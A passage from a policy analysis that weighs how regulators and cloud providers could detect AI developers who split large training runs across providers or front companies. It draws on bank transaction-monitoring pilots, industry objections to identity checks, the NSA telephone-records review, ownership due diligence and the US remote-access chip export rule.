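*Project Hertha*, a follow-up study by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, had more modest results. It simulated 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions at eight banks to test what the operator of a payment system could detect, since the operator sees payments between all the banks but knows little about each customer. The operator alone found 39 percent of the illicit accounts, while banks working alone found 44 percent. When the banks used the operator's warnings, they found 12 percent more illicit accounts, which would raise their share to about 49 percent. The improvement was 26 percent for kinds of laundering absent from the models' training data.

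The payment system's view was most useful for complex schemes that ran through many banks, which are the closest equivalent to a job split across providers. However, the simulation left out business accounts, and nearly all large cloud customers are businesses. More generally, it showed that a broad view with few details works best when combined with each institution's detailed knowledge. A regulator that adds up coded usage records should therefore send its alerts back to the providers, whose sales staff know the customer.

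### Transaction Monitoring Netherlands

Dutch banks went beyond simulation in July 2020, when ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank founded a company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), to look for suspicious patterns in their combined payments. Pinsent Masons reports that the Dutch government wanted joint monitoring because criminals often keep money at several banks to avoid notice. According to Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020), the founders expected a change in Dutch law that would permit collective monitoring.

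TMNL's design was close to the common code. According to the BIS Innovation Hub's 2023 description, TMNL monitored only payments by businesses. Before sending the data, the banks replaced company registration numbers, account numbers and names with pseudonyms that were meaningless without an encryption key.

The bill meant to give joint monitoring a legal basis went much further. In October 2022, the Dutch data protection authority objected that algorithms would monitor all transactions of Dutch account holders in one central database, and called the system "a banking dragnet" (IAPP, *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause 'unprecedented mass surveillance'*, 2022). The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, found that nobody had shown joint monitoring to be necessary and proportionate, and recommended removing it from the bill, according to the campaign group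 Privacy First.

The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, added in its formal opinion that sharing transactions would have limited effect because only Dutch institutions would take part. Missing providers therefore weaken the legal case for a scheme, because the intrusion on everyone in it is harder to justify when it can detect less. A national scheme for cloud companies could face the same objection if customers can easily rent computing power abroad.

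The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation allows joint monitoring only for high-risk customers and only after supervisors have checked the arrangement, according to PrivacyWeb's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken*. In July 2024 the banks decided that TMNL's model was incompatible with the regulation and began to wind it down, O'Donoghue (2024) reports in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*. The new rules do not apply until July 10, 2027, according to *European AML/CFT framework*, a page from the Dutch central bank (DNB).

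TMNL failed despite using pseudonyms, because the main objection was to the number of innocent customers under surveillance, and replacing their names does not reduce that number. A cloud scheme with a reporting floor of 10^24 operations would be easier to defend, because it would cover only large customers, nearly all of them companies. It could plausibly qualify as the kind of targeted monitoring that the European regulation permits for banks, though lowering the floor would weaken that argument.

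TMNL's founders also took a risk by building the company before they had the law they needed. Cloud providers would take a similar risk if they began to exchange customer information voluntarily, as Seferis and Fist suggest they might.

The Dutch government is still pursuing information sharing between banks. Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgang nieuwe anti-witwasaanpak* (2025), a December letter to parliament, describes a European pilot in which banks and the agencies that receive their reports exchange information about specific cases, using only powers they already have. The Dutch central bank and the data protection authority are each working with their European counterparts on separate guidance about what the new regulation allows. NL Times reports that Finance Minister Heinen wants to reopen the debate on joint monitoring. He argues that the country cannot be strict on criminals, protect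 privacy and reduce the regulatory burden all at once.

Sharing information case by case is easier to defend than monitoring everyone, but it requires a suspect, and a training job split across providers may not give any single provider reason to suspect the customer.

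## Whether broader collection would catch capable evaders

Coded records cannot expose a developer who buys each piece of a training job through a different front company. A regulator might respond by collecting much more, such as passports, bank details, login histories and lists of owners, and by collecting it from every customer. Opponents argue that this would fail for the following reasons:

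1. A capable evader supplies a false or borrowed identity.
2. Additional details about every customer therefore describe mostly honest customers.
3. Some honest customers will look suspicious, and investigating them uses up the time of the people who are supposed to find evaders.
4. Broad collection therefore catches few additional evaders, at a high cost in privacy.

Collecting more can mean checking more customers or asking each customer for more details. The argument is much stronger against checking more customers.

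### Who opposes broad identity checks

The most prominent opponent is the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives that advises the US president. In December 2022 the White House asked it what companies were doing to stop foreign hackers from misusing American servers. NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* concludes that making cloud companies verify their foreign customers would be "unlikely to decrease" the abuse.

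The hackers who most worry investigators work for governments and are the best at passing for Americans, with American internet addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. Others could move to uncooperative providers abroad or buy through a foreign reseller. NSTAC's briefers also expected the market in stolen identities to grow to meet the new demand, which would harm the people whose identities were stolen. A rule that applied only to foreigners would give hackers another reason to pose as Americans.

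NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023), the record of its September 26 meeting, shows a unanimous vote for the report. At the meeting, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, presented a milder version of the finding, that identity requirements "alone" were not likely to reduce abuse. Few supporters of identity checks would disagree with that version.

The finding rests on expert opinion. NSTAC acknowledges that it saw no rigorous studies comparing the possible approaches, and that nobody really knows how common the abuse is. Its briefers disagreed about identity checks. Some government officials expected the checks to improve the monitoring of threats, while another said the government had no data on whether they would be useful. Some people from the financial industry, which has used such checks for decades, thought even their own checks were of limited use.

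NSTAC's members also had a stake in the answer, because several of their companies would have had to pay for the checks. Tan led the study with Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, and the subcommittee included people from Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Cloudflare. Amazon replied that Schmidt had taken part as a member of NSTAC, according to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*. A senior Biden administration official told the same outlet that responsible companies in most industries know who their customers are. Mark Montgomery, who had directed a commission on American cybersecurity policy, called the report disappointing and wondered whether anyone in the industry wanted higher standards.

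The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reached a similar conclusion about the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule. Its *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) predicts that identity checks would be a "mere inconvenience to sophisticated state actors". Hackers could recruit Americans to open accounts for them or invent American customers, and the government might feel safer than it was. The institute was already studying alternatives with a group made up mostly of cloud companies, and Microsoft paid for part of that work.

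The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes technological innovation, makes the argument most directly. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* says evaders would use stolen payment details, disguise their identities, hide behind shell companies, or buy accounts that somebody else had already verified. (IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, means rented computing.) A rule should therefore assume that the customers the government most wants to find are the most likely to get around it.

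ITIF also explains that a rule about foreigners would lead providers to collect data on everyone. A foreign customer can claim to be American, so providers would have to ask Americans for proof too. Many customers would send scans of identity documents, and a provider that stored the scans would become a target for hackers.

Trade groups also objected. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, from a body whose members include major cloud companies, warns that the checks would take money from more useful security work and might force providers to stop offering free protection to small businesses and civil society groups. CCIA also sees a conflict with the data minimization principle in European law, and fears that foreign governments would copy the rule and use it against dissidents and journalists. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*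 (2024) asks the government to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. That request is hard to reconcile with the rest of the industry's case, because evaders who lie about their names will presumably lie on a certificate too, though a false certificate could at least be prosecuted.

### Watching behavior instead of checking papers

Most of these groups wanted cloud companies to look for bad behavior instead. The 2024 draft rule offered this option by exempting a provider from the identity requirement if the Commerce Department approved its program for deterring abuse. Joining a consortium of providers would count in its favor. Michael Daniel, a former Obama administration official who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry nonprofit, asked in The Record's article whether such methods might cost less and require companies to store less information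 about people. His organization partnered with the Institute for Security and Technology to study the question.

*Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025), the result of that study, describes how these programs work. When a customer signs up, the provider compares details such as internet address, location, email domain, company information and payment method. If these are inconsistent, the provider may ask the customer to turn off software that hides their location, or to hold an identity document up to a camera. Software then looks for unusual activity, especially in accounts that are new, have been idle for a long time, or resemble ones already caught. The provider can restrict, suspend or close an account, and use what it has learned to find similar ones.

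Kelly and Saade want providers to pool this knowledge through federated learning, in which each company keeps its own data and helps train a shared model, as in Project Aurora's most private arrangement. They would not make government agencies standing members of the consortium, partly because the public might see it as a surveillance program. Instead, the consortium would exchange tips with the agencies.

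This is a sensible way to catch hackers but poorly suited to finding a split training job. A hacker's server eventually does something recognizably bad, such as attacking another computer, whereas each piece of a split job is ordinary AI training by a customer who pays its bills. Detection software also improves by learning from confirmed cases, and there are no public cases of structuring for it to learn from. Nor can a shared model total a customer's use across providers.

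The industry preferred abuse programs as an alternative. Under the draft rule, an approved program would have excused a provider from identity checks but not from reporting AI training, as both CCIA and Kelly and Saade point out.

Profiling accounts may not involve less data than checking identities. Kelly and Saade suggest that providers build profiles of abusive accounts from "any and all observables", from the first sign-up to the moment of detection. Providers would also have to monitor honest accounts to recognize what is unusual. They would therefore hold more about each customer than a name, an address and a copy of a passport. The privacy advantage is that most of this data would stay with the provider, which already has much of it.

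### Hackers and training customers

These groups were thinking mainly of hackers who need very little computing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes attackers who rent a virtual private server, a small share of one machine, to hide where their traffic comes from. Others buy stolen logins to accounts that their owners no longer use.

The developer in the six-piece example pays $28 million for each piece and uses 30,000 chips for 19 days. A stolen credit card will not cover that, and a login to somebody's forgotten account will not provide that many chips. The provider's sales staff normally negotiate such a purchase, so they have time to ask questions. NSTAC heard that a key difference between banks and cloud companies was that customers expect to open a cloud account much faster than a bank account, but that difference largely disappears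 for customers of this size.

Hackers can also do without cloud companies. Kelly and Saade mention a network of more than 200,000 hijacked consumer devices that Chinese state hackers used to disguise their attacks. Hijacked home routers are useless for training a large AI model. If identity checks make the cloud less convenient, an AI developer has far fewer alternatives than a hacker, so NSTAC's prediction that checks would achieve little does not necessarily apply to AI developers.

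Some of the objections also apply to AI developers. Resellers can hide a developer just as they can hide a hacker. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, warns that hosting companies catering to criminals increasingly resell servers leased from legitimate providers, which may not know about it. Developers can also use providers abroad. A well-funded developer can even set up real companies, with real directors and bank accounts, that will pass verification, which most hackers don't bother to do.

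The first premise therefore holds for the best-funded evaders, but mainly because they can borrow an identity rather than forge one. Checking the same documents more carefully won't expose them.

NSTAC's point about looking American favors collecting more in one respect. Because the draft rule required training reports only on foreign persons, an evader could have avoided a report by running the job through an American front company. Covering American customers too would remove the incentive to use one. If the rule applied only to customers large enough to train a reportable model, it would collect nothing from the small businesses, dissidents and journalists whom the critics want to protect.

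### What identity checks can still achieve

Supporters of identity checks do not need to show that the checks stop everyone. Bryson Bort, founder of a company that simulates cyberattacks, told The Record that know-your-customer rules add a step but do not solve the problem by themselves. NSTAC's own prediction about the market in stolen identities implies that evaders would have to buy identities they do not need now.

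The price would hardly matter to a developer spending $167 million on a training job, but the number of people involved might. People have to sell the papers, serve as directors and open the bank accounts, and any of them could make a mistake or talk to the police. Six front companies would also each need a believable history. If two of them use the same login address, or a company supposedly based in one country always signs in from another, a provider could notice even if every document looks fine. So even false information can help a provider detect evasion if there is enough of it to compare.

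Evaders who won't risk false papers are easier to catch, because a verified name at each provider is enough to link their purchases. A name is basic information, so this supports checking identities but not collecting many more details.

The best reply concerns investigations after an attack. NSTAC accepts that tracing a past attack is "more attainable" than telling foreign and domestic customers apart in advance, though it takes time, money and labor. Kelly and Saade acknowledge that the record-keeping in the 2021 executive order was meant to close a common gap in police investigations, but they consider it more important to keep hackers off American servers.

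Records are probably more useful against secret AI training than against hacking. A hacker may be gone within days, while a large training job lasts for months, so an investigation could begin before it ends. If a regulator searches past usage for the source of an unreported model, it can use identity files to find whom to question, and even a customer who gave a false name may have used a real payment account.

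The records would be of limited use, because a government cannot undo the training and the developer may already have copied the finished model elsewhere. They would mainly help to punish the people responsible and deter others, and the threat of punishment is weak against a foreign government.

This reply also supports having providers keep records for investigators, perhaps for several years. Investigators don't need the government to hold a copy of every customer's file beforehand.

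### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose five evaders are hiding among cloud companies' customers. A check flags four of them, which is a generous assumption, but also wrongly flags 1 percent of honest customers, and an investigator spends 20 hours on each alert. These figures are invented, but they show how much the investigators' workload depends on the number of customers screened.

| | All 100,000 customers | The 500 largest customers |
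|---|---|---|
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 5 |
| Evaders flagged | 4 | 4 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.4% | 44% |
| Time needed | About 20,000 hours | About 180 hours |

The check finds the same evaders whether the agency screens every customer or only the 500 largest. Screening every customer would keep ten investigators busy for a year, and 250 out of every 251 alerts would be false. Screening only the 500 largest would produce nine alerts, so in a year the same investigators could spend more than 2,000 hours on each.

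Under a less generous assumption, the check flags only one evader in five. About one alert in a thousand is then real if the agency screens everyone. If it screens only the largest customers, one in six is real, which is a rate an agency can work with.

False alarms also hurt customers. NSTAC notes that a provider who mistakenly cuts off a legitimate customer can damage that customer's business and may have to compensate them, and that the provider has little legal protection. A company that loses access to its chips halfway through a $28 million training job would have a serious complaint.

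Screening only large customers works because a large training job is expensive even when it is split up. Each front company in the six-piece example spends enough to be among the 500. To stay out of the 500, the developer would need many more companies, each with its own paperwork and its own chance of a mistake. The groups that opposed the 2024 rule couldn't narrow the search this way. The hackers they had in mind were among the smallest customers, so only broad collection could have worked against them. Neither approach would turn up the name of an evader hiding behind a reseller, because that name is on neither the list of large customers nor the broader one.

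Asking for more details has a different effect. Suppose a rule adds ten details about each customer, and each detail looks wrong for 1 percent of honest customers, independently of the others. If the agency investigates whenever one detail looks wrong, the chance of flagging an honest customer is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6 percent

or about 48 of the 500 largest customers and 9,600 of the 100,000. This is what critics fear from collecting more. But the agency can instead wait until at least two details look wrong. It would then flag only about 0.4 percent of honest customers, or two of the 500, which is fewer than it would flag with a single detail.

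How many evaders a check catches depends on how convincing their documents are. If each detail has a 10 percent chance of giving an evader away, checking one detail catches 10 percent of such evaders. Checking ten details and flagging anyone with at least two suspicious ones catches 26 percent. In this case, checking the additional details catches more evaders and flags fewer honest customers.

If the front company's papers are as clean as an honest company's, each detail has only a 1 percent chance of looking wrong, and the agency is no more likely to flag the evader than anyone else, even if it checks a hundred such details. The second premise is therefore true of evaders with nearly perfect papers, but not of those whose papers are merely good. Nobody has measured how many evaders belong to each group. Real details are also not independent, because one unusual fact about an honest company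 often explains several others.

### What bulk telephone records contributed

The US government has already tried collecting a small amount of data about almost everyone. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathered nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies to find terrorists. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency that had access to classified evidence, assessed the results in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014).

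NSA analysts could search the records for a number only after an official found a reasonable suspicion that it was associated with terrorism. They could then look up the numbers it had been in contact with, the contacts of those numbers, and their contacts in turn.

Collecting everything in advance had three advantages over asking a telephone company about one suspect. Analysts got answers almost at once. They had records going back five years, while companies had to keep them for only 18 months. They could also see indirect connections they might never have thought to ask about.

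The government defended its surveillance by listing 54 counterterrorism successes, 12 of which involved the telephone records. The board sorted these 12 by what the records had contributed. Some cases belong in more than one row.

| What the records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
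| Helped to rank leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped to stop an attack | 0 |

Where the threat was to the United States itself, the board found no investigation whose result the telephone records had changed. The one unknown suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist organization and wasn't planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the program. In nearly all the cases where the records added details, the FBI had obtained the same information by other means.

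Congress replaced the program in 2015 with a narrower one, which also produced little. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, summarizes the board's later review. Between 2015 and 2019 the new program led to 15 intelligence reports. Two of them gave the FBI information it didn't already have, and only one led to a significant investigation.

The board held that a program this intrusive needed "a strong showing of efficacy", and asked whether less intrusive methods could have achieved the same results. It did not require the original program to have stopped an attack, recognizing that intelligence work is cumulative and one source is rarely decisive. Nobody has made a strong showing of efficacy for identity checks on all cloud customers. ITIF's complaint that the government had published little evidence for its rule is fair on this point.

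The comparison with cloud computing is far from exact. The telephone program covered millions of private individuals and could reveal their friendships, illnesses and politics, while a reporting scheme with a threshold of 10^24 operations would cover a much smaller number of companies. The scheme would intrude less on privacy, so it doesn't need to be as effective to be worthwhile.

Telephone records are also a poor guide to whether someone is a terrorist, because terrorists and honest people make similar calls. But a usage record directly measures what the compute regulator wants to know. The telephone program's low success rate is therefore weak evidence about how well a regulator could add up usage records.

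The NSA program is even weaker evidence on whether to ask large customers for more details. The NSA collected only a few facts about each call, and the records did not include the callers' names. The program was broad because it covered so many people. Its results are evidence against lowering the reporting floor far enough to cover ordinary businesses, and against verifying every small account in the hope of finding a few evaders.

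The comparison is discouraging for any scheme in one respect, because the telephone program was secret until June 2013 and its targets had less reason to change their habits. A cloud reporting rule would be public, so evaders could read it before renting any chips.

The board thought the government could manage without bulk collection mainly because investigators could ask telephone companies for a suspect's records. This worked because the companies had kept them. A compute regulator could likewise leave identity files with the providers until a usage total or some other evidence gave it a reason to request them.

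### Starting with identity checks

Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), took a position between the industry's and the Commerce Department's. They advised the department to go ahead with customer identification "despite its limitations", because it would help providers recognize potentially malicious customers. They wanted the department to refine the requirements with the providers so that the checks would work without costing too much.

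They advised against starting the AI training reports until American allies had agreed to similar rules. If only American providers had to report, developers with nothing to hide might rent elsewhere to avoid the bother, and so might those the government was looking for. They also asked the department to explain more clearly which risks it wanted to address by monitoring AI models.

Feldgoise and Dohmen are right to worry about foreign providers, but they acknowledge that identity checks have the same problem, and they wanted allies to match the identity rules too. Still, a provider can make some use of a verified name on its own, whereas calculating a customer's total compute use requires every provider's records.

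Identity checks alone would not detect structuring, because they don't add up a customer's purchases. They would still help prepare for a common customer code, and they are the part of the 2024 draft that still has a legal basis.

This order begins with the measure that affects the most people, which is a drawback. The draft would have made providers collect identity details from all their customers, most of whom will never train an AI model. That may be justified as a defense against hackers, its original purpose. A government concerned only with AI training could start with customers above the reporting floor, American as well as foreign, and leave out small accounts.

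## Establishing who owns the largest customers

To find a developer that buys computing through six real companies with genuine documents, somebody has to learn who owns those companies and whose money they are spending.

Establishing who owns the largest customers requires depth, which means investigating a few customers thoroughly. Critics of identity checks usually object to breadth, which means holding some data about everyone, as the telephone records program did. A rule can require either without the other.

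### Tracing a company to its owner

Shares in a company often belong to other companies, so finding the beneficial owner means tracing ownership through each of them. Suppose a holding company owns 60 percent of a cloud customer, and one person owns half of the holding company. That person's indirect stake is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent, which is over the 25 percent threshold that American banks and the 2024 draft rule both use. If five people own the holding company equally, each has an indirect stake of 12 percent, which is below the threshold.

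The holding company still controls the customer in both cases. Ownership rules therefore also cover whoever exercises control, for instance by appointing the directors. Control is harder to establish than a shareholding because it can rest on a loan, a private contract or a family tie, none of which appears in a list of shareholders.

American export law has used more than one test of ownership. A 2025 rule extended trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on a government blacklist, though a Federal Register notice suspended it from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026. For advanced chips, the test is where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A company with a 30 percent Chinese investor and an American majority owner would pass both tests, but a bank would want to know about the investor.

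### How a thorough check works

Banks call their more demanding investigation of risky clients enhanced due diligence. Practice varies, but a cloud provider that borrowed it would do roughly the following:

1. Confirm that the company exists, and identify its directors and the people who sign for it.
2. Trace the ownership through each holding company to the people or the parent at the top, with a document for every link.
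3. Find out which account pays, and how the company earned or raised the money.
4. Ask what the company does and why it needs the hardware, then compare the answer with its staff, its customers and its earlier work.
5. Have a senior manager decide whether to accept the customer.
6. Compare actual use with the stated plan, and repeat the check if the ownership or the use changes.

An ordinary identity check ends after the first step. The third and fourth steps probably matter most against a capable evader. Each front company in the six-piece example spends $28 million in 19 days and has to explain how it can afford that. Real directors and a real bank account aren't enough. The company would also need investors or revenue, and somebody who could talk convincingly about the model. A rich enough developer could arrange all this, but it would come close to building six actual AI companies.

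The third and fourth steps ask whether the purchase makes sense, which clean papers alone can't show.

Egan and Heim's proposal and *Governing Through the Cloud* both depend on having few customers to check. Suppose, as an illustrative figure, that one investigation costs $50,000 in staff time and outside research. Checking the 500 largest customers would cost $25 million, and each check would add less than 0.2 percent to the price of a $28 million job. Checking 100,000 customers would cost $5 billion, and would still be too expensive at any plausible cost per investigation.

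A more serious doubt is whether providers should be the ones checking. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models themselves, so they would be questioning competitors about unreleased products. They would also lose a large sale whenever they found something wrong. Banks also risk losing business this way, and they presumably look largely because they could be fined. Having to question competitors is a problem more specific to cloud providers. A rule could address it by letting the customer choose an outside auditor, who would tell the provider only whether the customer had passed.

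### Depth and data minimization

An ownership check collects about as much information on each customer checked as a commercial rule could require. The file may contain bank statements, a list of investors and a description of a secret project. Some of those investors are individuals, so the GDPR applies to part of the file, whereas it hardly applies to a usage record.

Data minimization limits data collection to what the purpose requires, and a thinner file seems inadequate for finding a hidden owner. A rule that investigated 500 customers out of 100,000 would also leave 99.5 percent of them alone. Whether that is more private than lighter checks on every customer depends on whether one counts the total intrusion or only the worst case. Counting the total seems right for companies, but there is a stronger case for separately considering a private investor whose finances end up in a stranger's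 file.

Limiting access to ownership records can partly meet that claim. In 2022 the European Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened registers of beneficial owners to the general public, finding it a serious interference with private life. Authorities and banks checking their clients could still use the registers. A compute rule could similarly let the provider or auditor keep the ownership file and give the regulator only a code for the ultimate parent, alongside the usage record. The regulator needs that code to link subsidiaries of the same parent across providers.

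The check can also stop early. A listed company with audited accounts might answer every question from public documents in an afternoon. Only a customer whose ownership or funding was still unexplained would have to hand over the remaining information.

### The American remote-access rule

A US export rule now depends on this kind of investigation. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the company itself is located, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A company that could not buy a chip in Malaysia could still rent one there, because the bureau had taken the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over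 a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It attaches the license requirement to the chips instead of the rental contract. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that gives such companies "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power. If a data center starts serving these companies after it has the chips, its owner or operator needs the license. Data centers that were already serving them have until February 17, 2027, to obtain one.

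"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a standard measure in export law. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 that is about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100 chips

which agrees with the estimate in 钛媒体's *美国纳管AI算力远程获取，海外数据中心出租算力将须许可*, an article from a Chinese technology news site. The measure neatly avoids the problem of number formats, because a chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers keeps the same rating.

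TPP measures capacity, not accumulated use, so a customer slightly below the limit could run its chips indefinitely without triggering the rule. At 40 percent utilization, 750 H100s, which is about the limit, perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, just under the European reporting threshold. But the limit is low compared with the six-piece example, whose 30,000 chips are 40 times over it. A single piece is enough to trigger the rule, so nobody has to add the six together.

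### How the rule adds up computing

The rule adds up capacity by facility. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to one data center or to "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Connected sites therefore share one limit, but unconnected sites apparently each have their own, even if the same provider owns them.

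How far it also adds together the computing supplied to different customers is less clear. Morrison Foerster describes computing supplied to "companies" with a parent in the listed countries, which suggests one total for all of them, but Wiley Rein's summary refers to computing supplied to "an entity", which suggests a separate total for each entity.

How many customers a data center has to investigate depends on whether the chip limit applies to all covered customers together or to each one separately. If they all count toward one total, 75 small firms renting ten chips each would reach the 750-chip limit together, so the operator would need to know the parent company of almost every customer. If each customer counts separately, the operator can ignore anyone renting fewer than 750 chips. A single total is better for detecting split purchases, though, because two sister companies with 500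 chips each would exceed it even if the operator hadn't noticed that they were related.

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires operators to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. The 2024 draft listed fields for a provider to fill in, while the new rule's summary describes something the provider must find out, which is closer to enhanced due diligence. A list of fields is easier to comply with, but a front company can complete it truthfully.

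The rule also amends the record-keeping part of the export regulations, which already required companies to keep transaction documents for five years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a related rule published in January, goes further by requiring applicants for chip licenses to give the government a list of remote users who are located in the countries of concern or have an ultimate parent there. The company receiving the chips must also check its own customers.

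One exemption requires knowing what the customer is computing. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a person sees online, need no license. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) adds that the access must be used only for that purpose and that reporting requirements apply. Recommender systems are trained models too, so a classifier that monitors a chip's power or memory might well fail to distinguish an exempt job from a forbidden one. The operator would have to rely on the customer's word or inspect the workload's content.

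### Which split purchases the rule would reveal

The table applies the rule to a developer whose ultimate parent is in China. Except in the first row, each purchase is 500 H100 chips, or 8 million TPP.

| Purchase | Over the limit? | What the operator has to discover |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 chips in one data center | Yes | The parent |
| Two subsidiaries in one data center | Yes, if all covered customers share one total | Both parents |
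| Two linked data centers | Yes | The parent, and that the sites count as linked |
| Two unlinked data centers | No | Nothing |
| Two purchases in one data center, one after the other | No | Nothing |
| Two purchases in one data center through a reseller | Yes | The reseller's customer, then its parent |
| Two front companies in one data center | Yes, on the same condition as two subsidiaries | The hidden owner of each |

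The November rule is weakest against customers who split their purchases, which the earlier schemes for adding up usage detect best. A regulator with coded usage records would easily see one customer buying from two unlinked data centers, or buying twice in succession. Under the November rule, no operator has to report those purchases, and no official adds them together.

The new rule handles resellers and front companies better than coded records do. The records show them as separate customers, while the rule covers indirect access and requires the operator to look for the owner. The rule works only as well as that search. Knowledge in export law includes having reason to know, so an operator cannot safely ignore a suspicious customer. But if an honest search finds nothing, the sale goes ahead and the government never learns of it.

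Splitting a large job into purchases under the limit would be cumbersome. To finish the job in the example within a year, a developer would need about 13 unlinked data centers, each running just under 750 chips. That is less convenient than using three providers, but newer methods of training across distant sites are making it easier.

The rule also leaves out many developers, including American and European companies that hide training runs. Its summary refers to overseas data centers, so the rule appears to exclude Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, which the unfinished 2024 draft was meant to cover.

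### How restricted companies reached chips through others

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was renting about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. A server maker partly owned by the Chinese firm Inspur had sold the servers containing the chips to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat, which rented them out. INF Tech could not have bought the chips without an American license, but renting them was apparently legal.

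No one in this chain needed a front company, and the operator knew its customer. The arrangement became public through newspapers because no one had to send a regulator a record of it. A Blackwell chip has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so the purchase was over six times the new limit. An operator that asked where the customer was headquartered would have learned everything the rule requires. The rule should work well on cases like this one, but that is little evidence of how it will work on customers who hide.

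The same month, the US Justice Department brought a case involving concealment, charging four people with illegally exporting Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, including 400 A100s that got through between October 2024 and January 2025. According to the charges, the buyer was a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which never took part in a real estate transaction, and about $3.9 million to pay for the scheme came by wire from China.

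These people bought chips instead of renting them, but a data center would face the same problem. Janford was a real American company, so a check of its registration would have confirmed that it existed, but a bank record and a question about its business would have raised obvious doubts. In a third case, Singapore prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 with lying to suppliers about who would end up using the servers. That investigation began with an anonymous tip.

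Three cases are too few to show which records work best, and all three are cases that somebody discovered. But the revealing facts in Florida were the source of the money and the nature of the business, which a thorough check examines in its third and fourth steps.

### Owners nobody has recorded

A thorough check can stall because no record available to the investigator shows who owns the customer. Many countries and American states let people form a company without recording who owns it. The United States created a federal register of beneficial owners to fix this, then in March 2025 exempted companies formed in the country from reporting to it. A front company in Delaware may therefore be harder to trace than one in Europe.

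Unlike a detective, the provider can make the customer prove who owns it, and refuse to sell if the customer cannot. This works less well when someone controls the customer through a private agreement, because the customer can produce a complete and accurate list of shareholders that leaves out the person giving the orders.

Resellers lengthen the chain. The operator depends on each reseller's own checks, and every added link gives it a better excuse for not knowing.

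Some data centers will not cooperate. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists possible consequences, including import restrictions and new license requirements for chips. These threats matter as long as American chips are much better than the alternatives. 钛媒体 expects some customers to move to Chinese chips, and thinks the cost of screening will favor large providers with compliance departments over small brokers. If so, the remaining customers would be easier to supervise, but American records would not cover those who left. The article, published two days before the rule took effect, also noted that there were no enforcement cases to show how officials would decide which facilities are linked.

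### Choosing whom to check

A developer that splits its job among enough front companies can keep them all out of the 500 largest customers. With a hundred companies, each would spend about $1.7 million, and investigating every customer that spends that much would bring back the cost and false alarms of a broad scheme.

A provider can choose which customers to check using warning signs that are easy to spot, such as a company formed last month, spending out of proportion to its revenue, or a bill that somebody else pays. But honest start-ups often show the same signs. Choosing some customers at random would be fairer and harder to anticipate.

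Random checks become more effective as the number of pieces grows. Suppose a regulator has auditors investigate 3 percent of these medium-sized customers each year, and an investigation exposes a front company half the time. Each company then has a 1.5 percent chance of exposure, and the chance that at least one of a hundred is exposed is

1 − 0.985^100 ≈ 78 percent

For six companies, the chance of detection would be only about 9 percent, so the largest customers would still need individual checks. The calculation assumes that investigations are independent. If the developer has found one ownership structure that auditors cannot trace and uses it a hundred times, the real chance could be far lower. But one exposed company might also lead investigators to the rest through a shared director or bank account.

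With 5,000 customers in the medium range, 3 percent would mean 150 investigations a year, fewer than a third of the number needed for the top 500. The other 4,850 would hand over only their coded usage records.
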